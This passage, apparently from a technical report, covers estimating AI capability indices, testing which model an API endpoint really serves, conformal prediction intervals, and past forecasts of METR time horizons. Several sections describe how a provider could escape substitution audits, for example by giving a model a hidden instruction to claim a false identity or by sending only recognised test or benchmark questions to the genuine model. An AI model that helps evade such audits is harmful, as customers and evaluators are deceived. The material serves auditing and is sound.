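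These figures depend on which models are listed as candidates as well as on their probabilities. If the name might refer to some third model, an analyst can reserve part of the probability for it and give it a wide distribution, such as the ±12.5 for an untested model whose compute is only roughly known.

### One estimate, two estimates or none

A single mixed estimate works well when the candidates are close. If their means differ by less than twice their standard deviation, the mixture has only one peak. For example, mixing the estimates for two snapshots at 150 and 152 raises the standard deviation only from 2 to 2.2.

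When there are only a few candidate models and their estimates are far apart, it is better to give a separate estimate for each than to combine them. Suppose a company wants to know whether the model's index exceeds 155. The probability is under 1% for the 150 snapshot and 93% for the 158 snapshot. The mixture gives 28%, which is reasonable as a single probability but doesn't show that the answer depends almost entirely on which snapshot is meant, something the company may be able to find out itself.

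In that case it makes sense to ask for the dated version name, the provider, the reasoning effort and the harness. Learning which snapshot the company uses would narrow the 90% range from 12.8 points to 6.6, and may only require checking a configuration file.

When a question doesn't specify the test conditions, an analyst should report the result for each setting separately, or ask which one the user has in mind, instead of mixing the results. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are both correct. The first was measured under conditions common to all models, and the second with tools that suit Astra. Giving each a probability of a half and reporting 81.3% would produce a score that no one observed under any conditions. The same applies to reasoning effort when the user can choose it.

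Declining to give an estimate is sensible when nobody can list the likely candidates. An anonymous model could be a small variant of a released model or the developer's next flagship, and any probabilities for these possibilities would be invented. If the model has taken some tests, though, its scores give an estimated capability index for the tested endpoint on the test date, even if nobody knows who made the model.

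### What a model says about itself

The easiest way to identify a model is to ask it, but the answer may not reveal the exact version. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) put identity questions to four open-weight models and their quantized versions, 500 times each. The answers gave only the family name and the developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Fewer than 5% of the answers to questions about parameter count or quantization were right, and many were refusals or invented figures.

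A provider can also change a model's answer about its identity with a hidden instruction. When Cai, Shi and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama, made by Meta, the models usually gave that identity. A few answers contradicted the instruction, but such exceptions are not a reliable way to identify a model.

In terms of the mixture, evidence changes the probabilities only if it's likelier under one candidate than under another:

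new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A / probability of the evidence if B)

If both snapshots would give the same family name, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 70 to 30. The answer is more useful when the candidates come from different families, as long as nobody has tampered with the instructions.

### Comparing outputs with a known copy

A stronger approach compares the endpoint's responses with those of a trusted copy of the model. Model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues introduced, asks whether two sets of responses could have come from the same distribution. It measures the similarity of two responses by the number of positions at which their words or characters match, and then calculates a distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

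MMD = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the endpoint − 2 × average similarity between them

If two responses from the reference match at 20 positions on average, two from the endpoint match at 22, and one from each match at 18, the distance is 20 + 22 − (2 × 18), or 6. If the two distributions were identical, the distance would be about zero. To estimate how large it could be by chance, the test either shuffles the responses between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time, or calculates it for fresh pairs of samples from the reference.

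Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with ten responses to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The median detection rate for quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%. The test nearly always separated models from different families. It did worse within the Llama family, detecting 75% of swaps between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and analysts often need to tell such closely related models apart.

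Cai, Shi and colleagues got much weaker results from a similar set-up. For smaller quantized models, the detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually near the 5% expected from chance. With larger models, a provider could escape detection by substituting only a fifth of the responses. Text classifiers they trained to tell quantized models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than chance.

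An undetected substitution may not matter much for a capability estimate. In one set of benchmark runs, quantizing Llama 3 70B changed its average on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, only from 78.2% to 77.8%. Quantizing the 8-billion-parameter version had a larger effect, lowering its score on a mathematics benchmark from 20.4% to 15.2%. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relation between the distance separating two output distributions and the difference in coding accuracy, with an R² of 0.39. A large distance is therefore a reason to retest the endpoint, but it can't be converted directly into index points.

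### When an honest provider looks dishonest

These tests detect differences in behaviour, but an honest provider can cause such differences too. It may use a different sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, or add its own instructions to every prompt.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this by setting the alarm threshold across 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. At that threshold, with 200 requests for short answers, model equality testing never detected a provider that replaced 10% of its responses. The rank-based uniformity test also never did. It checks whether the endpoint's responses are spread evenly among the reference model's when ranked by likelihood. According to *AgentProv* (2026), that test's developers had reported greater power than model equality testing. TokenRhythm had to adapt both tests and was promoting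 its own test, but the comparison shows how much a test's power can depend on knowing the provider's settings.

TokenRhythm's method scores how surprising each response is under the claimed model:

z = Σ (surprise of each token − expected surprise) / √(Σ variance of the surprise)

It first finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores average zero. This removes most of the effect of ordinary settings, because a changed setting shifts all the responses together. It then counts the responses that score above 3, since a substitute model leaves a few outliers even after this adjustment.

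With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints with no substitution. It failed when the substitute was closely related to the claimed model. When Qwen3.6-27B replaced Qwen3.8-27B in long responses, the detection rate was 69% if the older model came from one provider and zero if it came from the developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests didn't help. The method requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't check a closed model.

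Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, need only text and a trusted endpoint. They ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models have persistent favourites. For each of five such questions, they collect 1,000 reference answers and 50 from the suspect endpoint, and compare the counts with a chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

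This gives a p-value for each question, the probability of so large a difference if the endpoints were the same. The method combines the five p-values as follows:

T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

The formula gives most weight to the questions with the clearest differences. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined value is 0.005, so one revealing question is enough to detect a difference.

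Miao and colleagues tested 16 current models in all 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute. For the four claimed models they examined in detail, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct at 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048. In simulations, five answers per question were enough to identify the substitute from the 15 possibilities with 98% accuracy. That figure is optimistic because the simulated answers came from the same stored counts used as the reference.

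Changed settings can make an unchanged model fail this test too. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but asked for short, lowercase or JSON-formatted answers, or told the model to choose uniformly, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. Similarly, the audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of swaps to a different model, but also 61% of changes between minimal and high reasoning effort in the same model. Unlike a flag for lowercase answers, a flag for changed reasoning effort is useful when estimating capability, because effort can move the index by as much as a new snapshot does.

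### Watching a name over time

Only a comparison with an earlier sample from the official endpoint can show that the official name now points to a different model. A comparison with the endpoint's current outputs would not reveal the change, because both sides of the comparison would change together.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that sends a fixed set of prompts and accumulates evidence of change as the responses arrive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that looks for prompts where two possible next tokens are almost tied, so that even a slight change to the model alters which one it tends to choose. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that uses only text.

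Such a monitor gives the date of a change, so an analyst knows which scores to keep apart. It can't show whether the model became stronger or weaker. Behaviour can also shift while the provider still considers the model the same, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out, so a change doesn't always mean a new snapshot.

### From a test result to an interval

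To use a test result in the mixture, an analyst needs the test's error rates. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured them for two tests on six endpoints whose models they knew, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to a few crafted questions, wrongly flagged 3% of genuine cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.7% of genuine cases and missed 18.7% of substitutions.

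Suppose the same error rates apply to the snapshots at 150 and 158, and the endpoint claims to serve the 150 snapshot.

| Evidence | Probability of the 158 snapshot | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 30% | 147.1 to 159.9 |
| Passes model equality testing | 8% | 146.8 to 157.3 |
| Passes LLMmap | 2% | 146.7 to 153.8 |
| Fails LLMmap | 93% | 151.2 to 161.2 |

If a model passes model equality testing, the range is still more than ten points wide, because the test misses nearly a fifth of substitutions. Passing LLMmap leaves little doubt about which model it is. The last row is valid only if no third model is possible, which is rarely safe to assume with a reseller.

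The error rates would probably be higher for two snapshots of one model. The trial replaced GPT-5 with a small GLM model, Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary one, and all of these pairs may be easier to tell apart. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai, Shi and colleagues warn that a provider could do the same with benchmark questions, in which case the scores would be accurate for the named model but not for the one customers receive.

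Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' results from the resellers also show that checking a model's identity and measuring its capability can lead to different conclusions about whether a service is selling the advertised model. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, against 83.8% through Google, for unknown reasons. At another endpoint, the responses sold as GPT-4o mini looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When the researchers ran that model themselves, it scored within two percentage points of GPT-4o mini on the science benchmark GPQA but 11 points lower on competition mathematics. Four of the 11 endpoints that failed matched a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, so saving money can't explain every mismatch.

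Hardware could eventually provide firmer proof of which model is running. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed environment that certifies which weights are loaded, and Cai, Shi and colleagues measured a throughput loss of less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. The provider has to agree to this, and until it does, an analyst can put the most trust in scores from the developer's own endpoint, recorded with a dated snapshot and the full evaluation setting.

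## Setting the width from past errors

The intervals so far add up known sources of error, so they leave out any source the analyst overlooked. Predictions of earlier models' results can fill this gap if they were made before the results were seen, because how far they missed reflects every source of error, including those nobody had thought of.

Weather forecasters have long used past errors to set the width of their uncertainty ranges. The US National Hurricane Center surrounds a storm's predicted path with a cone made of circles, one for each forecast time. It sizes each circle to contain two thirds of its forecast errors at that lead time over the previous five years. The circles grow with lead time because errors have been larger for later positions. Every storm in the same ocean basin gets the same circle sizes for the season.

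Intervals calculated from a formula alone can be unreliable outside the range of the data. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated how a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls as training compute grows. Beyond the range of compute used for the fit, 95% intervals from ordinary regression contained only 61.3% of the results, while 90% intervals with widths based on past errors contained 89.7%. The regression intervals were confidence intervals, so if they left out the scatter of individual runs, part of the shortfall comes from using the wrong kind of interval. The data were also synthetic, which makes the 89.7% coverage easier to achieve than it would be with real models.

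### The rank rule

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval. The split version has four steps:

1. Fit the estimator on some of the models and keep the others out of the fit.
2. Predict each of the n models kept out, and record how far off the prediction was, ignoring the sign.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error at rank ⌈(n + 1) × 0.9⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and put that distance on either side of the new estimate.

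The models in the second step must be separate because a fitted line passes closer to the models it was fitted on than to new ones.

Suppose the invented example includes 19 more models that have an index but that the analyst kept out of the fit. Their errors, in index points, are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 2.7, 3.1, 3.5, 3.9, 4.4, 4.8, 5.3, 5.9, 6.6, 7.4, 8.7 and 11.2. The rule gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 8.7. The target's 90% interval is therefore 148 ± 8.7, a little wider than the ±7.6 from the regression formula.

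*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) sets out the reasoning behind the rule. If the new model is exchangeable with the 19 past ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks when all the errors are sorted by size, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest past error. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or the estimator is bad. A bad estimator has large past errors, so its intervals are wide.

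The same rule can correct an interval that already exists. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues did this with intervals that language models gave for their own answers to estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), they measured how far each true answer fell outside the stated interval:

excess = larger of (lower limit − actual) and (actual − upper limit)

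The excess is negative when the answer falls inside the interval. The researchers ranked the excesses by the same rule and moved both limits of each interval outward by the excess that rule selected. The models' 99% intervals had contained the answer only about 65% of the time before the correction, and contained it about 99% of the time afterward. The interval score, where lower is better, also improved, falling by 54% for GPT-4o mini. But the researchers had split a single pool of 1,000 questions in half, so the old and new cases were alike by design, as they rarely are in capability estimates.

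### How many past errors are enough

With nine past errors, the rule gives 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the largest error sets the width. With eight, it gives 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth error, so no finite interval has guaranteed 90% coverage. *CLAPS* (2025) states both the rule and the convention for this case, which is to make the interval infinitely wide.

| Past errors | Rank that sets the width | Chance that the interval's real coverage is below 80% |
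|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9th, which does not exist | No finite interval |
| 9 | 9th, the largest | 13% |
| 19 | 18th | 8% |
| 99 | 90th | Under 1% |

The last column, which assumes independent errors, is needed because the 90% is an average over all the sets of past errors an analyst might have collected. A particular set may contain unusually small errors, which would make every interval based on it too narrow. With nine errors, the largest sets the width. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, the correct half-width is 6.4, but the largest of nine could easily be anywhere from 4.2 to 10.8. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) covers methods that guard against an unlucky set by aiming for a higher level than the one wanted, but these need more past errors than a small record has.

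Few leading models have the measurements this requires. Costa found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Even if an analyst could fit an estimator without those seven and save them all for checking, setting the width from the largest error would support a claim of at most 87.5% coverage. With fewer past errors, it is more honest to claim lower coverage. An 80% interval needs only four past errors, since 5 × 0.8 = 4.

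Counting scores instead of models makes a record of past errors look longer than it is. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted several scores for each of 27 models, but an estimator that underestimates a model probably does so on most benchmarks. For judging how far off the estimate for the next model will be, the record therefore has about 27 cases, regardless of the number of scores per model. With one error per model, the 26th smallest error would set the width.

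### Why the next leading model is a special case

*KMM-CP* (2026) calls exchangeability "rarely realistic in practice", and it is unrealistic for successive leading models. Developers build these models to go beyond the existing ones, so the invented target was certain to use more compute than all eight reference models. If order carried no information, as exchangeability assumes, the chance would have been one in nine. People also ask for estimates of these models because they are extreme.

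This matters because errors tend to grow with distance. Suppose an analyst has a long record of errors, all from models near 10^25 operations, where the regression formula gives a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Ranking those errors would give an interval of about ±5.2 points. By the same formula, that interval would contain the index of a model at 10^26 only 82% of the time, and at 10^27 only 65% of the time. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found an almost fivefold rise in error for stronger models, which suggests that the gap can be even bigger.

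Training methods change too, so even a new model with ordinary compute may not resemble the past cases. The estimator also changes whenever someone adds new models to the fit, so past errors came from a slightly different procedure than the one now in use.

### Scaled errors

The plain rule gives every model the same width. Scaled errors remove that restriction by dividing each past error by the standard deviation that the estimator predicted for that model:

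scaled error = |actual − predicted| / predicted standard deviation

The analyst sorts the scaled errors and picks one, q, by the same rank rule. The new interval is the estimate ± q × the target's predicted standard deviation. *CLAPS* calculates the square of that standard deviation by adding the noise in individual results to the uncertainty about the fitted function, much as the regression formula does.

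Suppose q, the 18th smallest of the 19 scaled errors, is 2.2. The regression formula with eight reference models used a multiplier of 1.94, so its intervals would need to be about 13% wider to fit the observed errors.

| Training compute | Regression formula | Plain past errors | Scaled past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | ±6.2 | ±8.7 | ±7.0 |
| 10^26 | ±7.6 | ±8.7 | ±8.7 |
| 10^27 | ±10.9 | ±8.7 | ±12.4 |

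Scaled past errors widen the far interval by 1.5 points and the near one by 0.8. Unscaled errors widen the interval by 2.5 points at 10^25 and narrow it by 2.2 at 10^27, which is the reverse of what is needed. Scaling also requires a weaker assumption than the unscaled rule, since the errors may grow with distance as long as they grow about as fast as the estimator predicts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi used a simple related method, measuring each error as a proportion of the loss.

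Some evidence from another field suggests that scaling helps most on unfamiliar cases. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested scaling on the boxes that a computer draws around objects in driving scenes. Unscaled intervals had the highest coverage, but they were so wide that they had the worst interval score on all three datasets. Scaling seemed to help most when a detector trained on one dataset was used on another. Even then, widening the boxes fixed fewer bad predictions than it did on familiar images, so it did not undo the effect of the change of dataset.

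The predicted standard deviations may themselves be poor. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026), a method for clinical decisions, handles this with a setting, β, for how much to trust them:

scale = 1 + β × (target's uncertainty / average uncertainty − 1)

When β is 0, every case gets the same width, and when β is 1, the width is proportional to the predicted uncertainty. For a target at 10^27, whose uncertainty is about 1.75 times that of a model in the middle of the data, a β of 0.5 gives a scale of 1.375. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) describes another method, which sets the scale from a case's nearest neighbours. This is less suitable for a model beyond the edge of the data, because all its neighbours are on one side.

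No choice of scale helps if the estimator has no information that the target is unusual. For the first reasoning model at 10^25, the distance formula gives the smallest standard deviation in the table, so dividing past errors by it would not have widened the interval.

### Giving some past errors more weight

Some past models resemble the target more than others, and their errors ought to count for more. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to do this without losing the coverage guarantee when the mix of cases changes. Each case gets a weight proportional to a likelihood ratio:

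w(x) = how common x is among new cases / how common x is among past cases

The half-width is the smallest error for which past errors up to that size carry at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new model, whose error is treated as infinite because its result isn't known yet. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that with equal weights, this is the same as the rank rule. The interval widens if the new cases are like those that were hard to predict, and narrows if they are like easier ones.

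Suppose 15 of the 19 past models are small and four are large, but half of new models are large. Each small model then gets a weight of 0.63 and each large one 2.38. If the target is large, it holds 11% of the total weight. That leaves 89% for the past errors, so no finite 90% interval exists, even though 19 equally weighted errors would have been enough. A finite 90% interval requires the target's share to be at most 10%.

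*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this cost as a smaller effective sample, for which the usual rule of thumb is:

effective number of cases = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Here the 19 past models provide about as much evidence as 13 would. The rule of thumb overstates the evidence for the large target, because only four of the past models closely resemble it.

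The method assumes that the mix of model features can change but the relation between those features and capability stays the same. Reasoning models broke that assumption by scoring higher at the same compute. *KMM-CP* notes that the method also needs past cases across the whole range where new ones can fall. The largest reference model took 5 × 10^25 operations, so at 10^26 the likelihood ratio has a denominator of zero. Weighting can correct for a record with too few large models, but not for one with no models as large as the target.

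Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, drop the assumption that the relation stays fixed. The analyst chooses the weights in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight if the relation seems to be drifting. The new case has a weight of 1. In the form that *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives, the guarantee becomes:

coverage ≥ 90% − Σ (case i's share of the weight × distance for case i)

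The distance, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the joint distribution of the data would change if case i and the new case swapped places. If exchangeability holds, every distance is zero and the guarantee is not reduced. If every distance is 0.1, the guarantee falls to about 81%. For a model that differs completely from all earlier ones, the distances approach 1 and the guarantee becomes uninformative. The formula shows why favouring recent cases can help, but it can't be used to calculate the actual coverage because nobody knows the distances for real models.

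Favouring recent cases also widens the interval when the record is short. Suppose the new case has a weight of 1 and each past case counts 5% less than the one after it, so the latest past case has a weight of 0.95. With the 19 errors above, the largest error now sets the width, whatever order the errors occurred in, and the interval grows from ±8.7 to ±11.2. With a discount of 10% per case, no record, however long, would give a finite 90% interval, because the past cases would need at least nine times the weight of the new one and their total always falls short of that.

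### Widening after a miss

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a different approach in 2021, adaptive conformal inference, which reacts to misses as they happen. It keeps a running value, α, for the share of misses that the next interval should allow. After each result, it updates the value:

new α = old α + γ × (0.1 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the result fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The target long-run share of misses is 0.1, and γ sets the step size. A miss lowers α, which widens the next interval, while a hit raises α slightly and narrows it.

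With γ at 0.05, each miss lowers α by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. The table shows two misses in a row. It starts from the 19 past errors and adds each new error to the record.

| Prediction | Plain rule, always at 90% | Level used by the adaptive rule | Adaptive interval | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ±8.7 | 90% | ±8.7 | 9.5 |
| Second | ±9.5 | 94.5% | ±11.2 | 12.0 |
| Third | ±11.2 | 99% | No finite interval | |

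The plain rule's intervals also widen, because the new errors join the list, but they widen more slowly. After the second miss, the adaptive rule's level rises to 99%, and 21 past errors are too few to give a finite interval at that level. Every infinite interval counts as a hit, so α slowly rises again, but the third prediction and the five after it all get infinite intervals. A smaller step avoids this. With γ at 0.01, two misses raise the level only to 91.8%, and the largest past error still gives a finite width.

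The method is attractive because its guarantee holds however the models change. The share of misses must approach 10% in the long run, and after T predictions it differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ) / (γ × T). But for 20 models and a γ of 0.05, that limit is 95 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. It takes about 200 models to bring the limit below 10 points. The method also needs each result before the next prediction, and results for a model that its developer keeps in-house may never become available. With only a handful of leading models a year, the adaptive rule is still a sensible way to widen the interval after a surprise, but there are too few predictions to rely on its guarantee.

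### Calibrating in the direction of extrapolation

An analyst can get evidence about predictions beyond the data, which reweighting cannot provide, by treating the largest measured models as if they were unmeasured. The analyst sorts the models by compute, holds out the largest, fits the estimator on the rest and records the error. The analyst then repeats this with the two largest held out, then the three largest, and so on. The held-out sets are nested, each containing the one before, and like the real target, they all lie above the fitted models in compute. The analyst then sets the width of the target's interval from the errors made at about the target's distance from the fitted models.

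A bootstrap can't do this job, because every refit uses the same kind of curve and repeats any error in its shape.

Suppose that capability in the invented example rises by 12 index points per tenfold increase in compute up to 10^25 and by only 4 after that, with no scatter among individual models. A straight line fitted to all eight reference models still has a slope of 8, passes through 140 at 10^25 and predicts 148 at 10^26. The true value there is 145.6. The eight models lie only about one index point off the line, so the usual scatter of 3 points would hide the bend. Bootstrap refits would also give straight lines, and most of them would predict too high a value.

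Holding out the largest models exposes the problem. The table gives the actual index minus the prediction.

| Models used for the fit | 1.6 times the largest fitted | 2.5 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest five | −1.8 | −3.2 | −4.6 |
| Smallest six | −2.0 | −3.2 | |
| Smallest seven | −2.1 | | |

All six errors are negative, and their size grows with distance. The target has twice the compute of the largest reference model, so its error should lie between about −2 and −3.2. The true error is −2.4.

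With real scatter, the pattern would be much harder to see. These six errors come from only three models, so an unusual result for the largest model would affect three of them. The rank rule would need nine independent errors at roughly the target's distance, and a record that covers little more than a factor of 25 in compute can't provide them. Fitting on five or six models also gives less precise lines than fitting on all eight, so the errors will tend to overstate the final uncertainty a little. The larger risk is that they understate it. Nested sets measure the estimator's errors only within the known range, and the calibration assumes that errors further out will be similar in size. A break that begins just past the largest reference model would not appear in the nested sets.

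### Bias and scatter

An analyst who records only the size of past errors can't tell whether the predictions were too high or too low. If they have been too low about as often as too high, the errors are scatter, and the interval should be wider. If nearly all have been too low, the estimator is biased, and it makes more sense to raise the estimate.

Suppose the 19 past models did 5 points better than predicted on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points around that average.

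| Treatment | 90% interval for the target | Total width |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the sign and widen | 138 to 158 | 20 points |
| Add 5 points to the estimate | 146.1 to 159.9 | 13.8 points |

Both intervals would contain about 90% of results if the bias continued. Most of the first interval's lower half covers values that rarely occur, and nearly all the results outside it are from models stronger than its upper limit. Underestimating a model is the worse error for someone worried about dangerous capabilities. The second interval allows for error in the 5-point correction, which has a standard error of 0.9 points.

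That standard error also helps determine whether there is a bias to correct. An average miss of 5 points is more than five standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the average miss were 1 point, only about one standard error from zero, shifting every estimate by a point would mostly fit noise. With three or four past models, only a very large bias would be detectable. The negative errors in the nested example average less than 3 points in size, so three models with ordinary scatter could not have established that bias.

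Ranking the past errors with their signs corrects for the average miss and the scatter at once. With 19 signed errors, the interval runs from the estimate plus the lowest error to the estimate plus the highest. The new error has an 18 in 20 chance of falling between those two errors, so coverage is 90%, and the interval shifts up or down with the errors. This coverage requires at least 19 errors because each end of the interval must leave out 5%. With fewer, the analyst has to estimate the average miss and the scatter separately and assume a shape for the error distribution, which brings back some of the assumptions that conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

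A shift also assumes that the cause of the bias is still there. If the estimator was wrong about reasoning models because the reference set had none, adding some to the fit removes part of the bias, and shifting the new estimate by the old average error would correct for that part twice. The shift should be the average error that the current version of the estimator makes on models kept out of its fit.

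## How predictions for new models have turned out

Few predictions about leading AI models were recorded before the results arrived, and most of those were single numbers. Cai and colleagues note that earlier methods of predicting a model's scores gave no intervals. We can therefore check how far predictions missed more easily than how often results fell within a predicted interval.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

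Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. Before METR published its results, an independent forecaster tried to estimate both models' time horizons from published benchmark scores.

The forecaster added four benchmarks to Epoch's index, because some recent models had few other scores, and refitted it on ten agentic or difficult reasoning benchmarks. They then fitted a straight line from that index to the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, using eight models from 2025 and giving more weight to the stronger ones.

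The method had only three scores for Codex and four for Opus. The models shared one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. The method still placed Opus far ahead because Opus had done very well on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that was the hardest benchmark according to the fit. The forecaster distrusted this estimate, suspecting that each company had announced the results that suited it. Anthropic's earlier models had also done slightly worse on METR's tasks than the fitted line predicted, and several of OpenAI's had done better. The forecaster guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex, while a poll of the forecaster's Twitter followers gave 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for Codex, both without intervals.

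On 20 February, METR published values of 14.5 hours for Opus and 6.5 for Codex (*AGI Progress Journal*, 2026), which it corrected in March to 12.0 and 5.8. The table compares the predictions with both sets of values. It also includes a naive rule, which assumes that each new model equals GPT-5.2, the previous record holder. A miss of 1.5 means a prediction was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5.

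| Prediction | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Average miss, first values | Average miss, corrected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's guess | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| Poll of followers | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Same as GPT-5.2 | 6.6 hours (5.9 corrected) | 6.6 hours (5.9 corrected) | 1.49 | 1.43 |

The first values are the fairer comparison because the forecaster had fitted the line to METR's uncorrected figures. The forecaster barely beat the naive rule, and the followers did slightly worse than it. With only two models, differences this small could easily be luck. But the adjustments for the developers' past results failed, because Anthropic's model beat the guess and OpenAI's fell short of it. The distrusted ARC-AGI-2 score had pointed in the right direction.

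On the day METR published, the forecaster added a refit that included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been released with many benchmark scores. Those scores made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, look harder. The same score on an easier benchmark implies less capability, so Opus's estimate dropped although nobody had retested it. The refit reversed the ranking of Opus and Codex, putting Codex slightly ahead, with Gemini leading both at 11 hours. One new reference model can reverse a ranking when an estimate rests on four scores. METR's measurements put Opus's horizon at about twice Codex's.

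Uncertainty in the index also makes the predicted horizon uncertain. Epoch AI later gave Codex an index of 156.2, with a 90% interval from 153.7 to 159.7. GPT-5 has an index of 150 and a corrected horizon of 3.4 hours. Judging from these two models alone, an error of three index points would shift the predicted horizon by about 30%.

### How much of the miss is METR's

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) reproduces METR's 95% intervals, which run from 3.2 to 14.3 hours for Codex and from 5.3 to about 66 hours for Opus. Together, the two intervals contain every prediction in the table. On a logarithmic scale, the forecaster missed each corrected value by only about 0.8 standard deviations of measurement error, with the standard deviation estimated from the side of the interval where the guess fell.

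The Opus result was especially uncertain because most of the tasks behind the original time horizon calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Using only its private tasks, METR estimated Opus's time horizon at 7.2 hours, which is lower than both the forecaster and the followers guessed.

Measurement error doesn't explain the whole miss. The choice of tasks causes errors that the models share, and a line fitted to METR's earlier values already includes some of that shared error. Donahue's fit suggests that the shared error is large. When he left out one model at a time and predicted its horizon from the others, the median error was 9%, far smaller than METR's intervals would suggest if the errors were independent. The line can't account for the extra noise near the end of the suite, or for a change in METR's method between the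 forecast and the result.

### Two forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview

Donahue predicted a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. He fitted a line to 14 models from the reasoning era, using an index built mostly from developers' own scores. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.977.

Donahue also fitted the line to a random 60% of the models a thousand times and got a 90% range of 14.5 to 21.5 hours. This range shows how far the line moves when the reference models change, so it is closer to a confidence interval than to a prediction interval. It also assumes that the relation stays linear. With all 19 models that had both measurements, the same procedure gave 12.4 to 23.4 hours. He also tried six shapes of curve on those 19 models. Their predictions ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours, and four of the six fell outside the range of 12.4 to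 23.4 hours.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, used values of Anthropic's internal version of the index, read off a chart. Its line fitted even better, with an R² above 0.99, and predicted a time horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, two and a half times Donahue's estimate. A close fit to past models evidently did little to narrow the range of predictions for a new one.

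| Forecast | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue, straight line | 16.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Donahue, quadratic curve | 16.1 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Anthropic's internal index | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| METR's result for an early version | At least 16 hours | 3.1 hours |

All three forecasts of the 50% horizon are at or above the lower bound, so that result can't be used to rank them. On the 80% horizon, Donahue's straight line was 13% too low and the internal-index forecast was 77% too high. But METR had tested a version from February or March, while both forecasts used scores from the version Anthropic launched in April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by the same consultant, cites tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tasks. If the launched version is also better at software,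 the internal-index forecast was off by less than 77% and Donahue's by more than 13%.

The consultant's estimate for the launched version later fell 16%, to 33.8 hours, and the estimate for its 80% horizon fell to 4.6 hours. There was no new METR result for that version, and only the input data had changed. Anthropic had recalculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, which changed the values for every model and therefore the line.

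### Eleven months ahead

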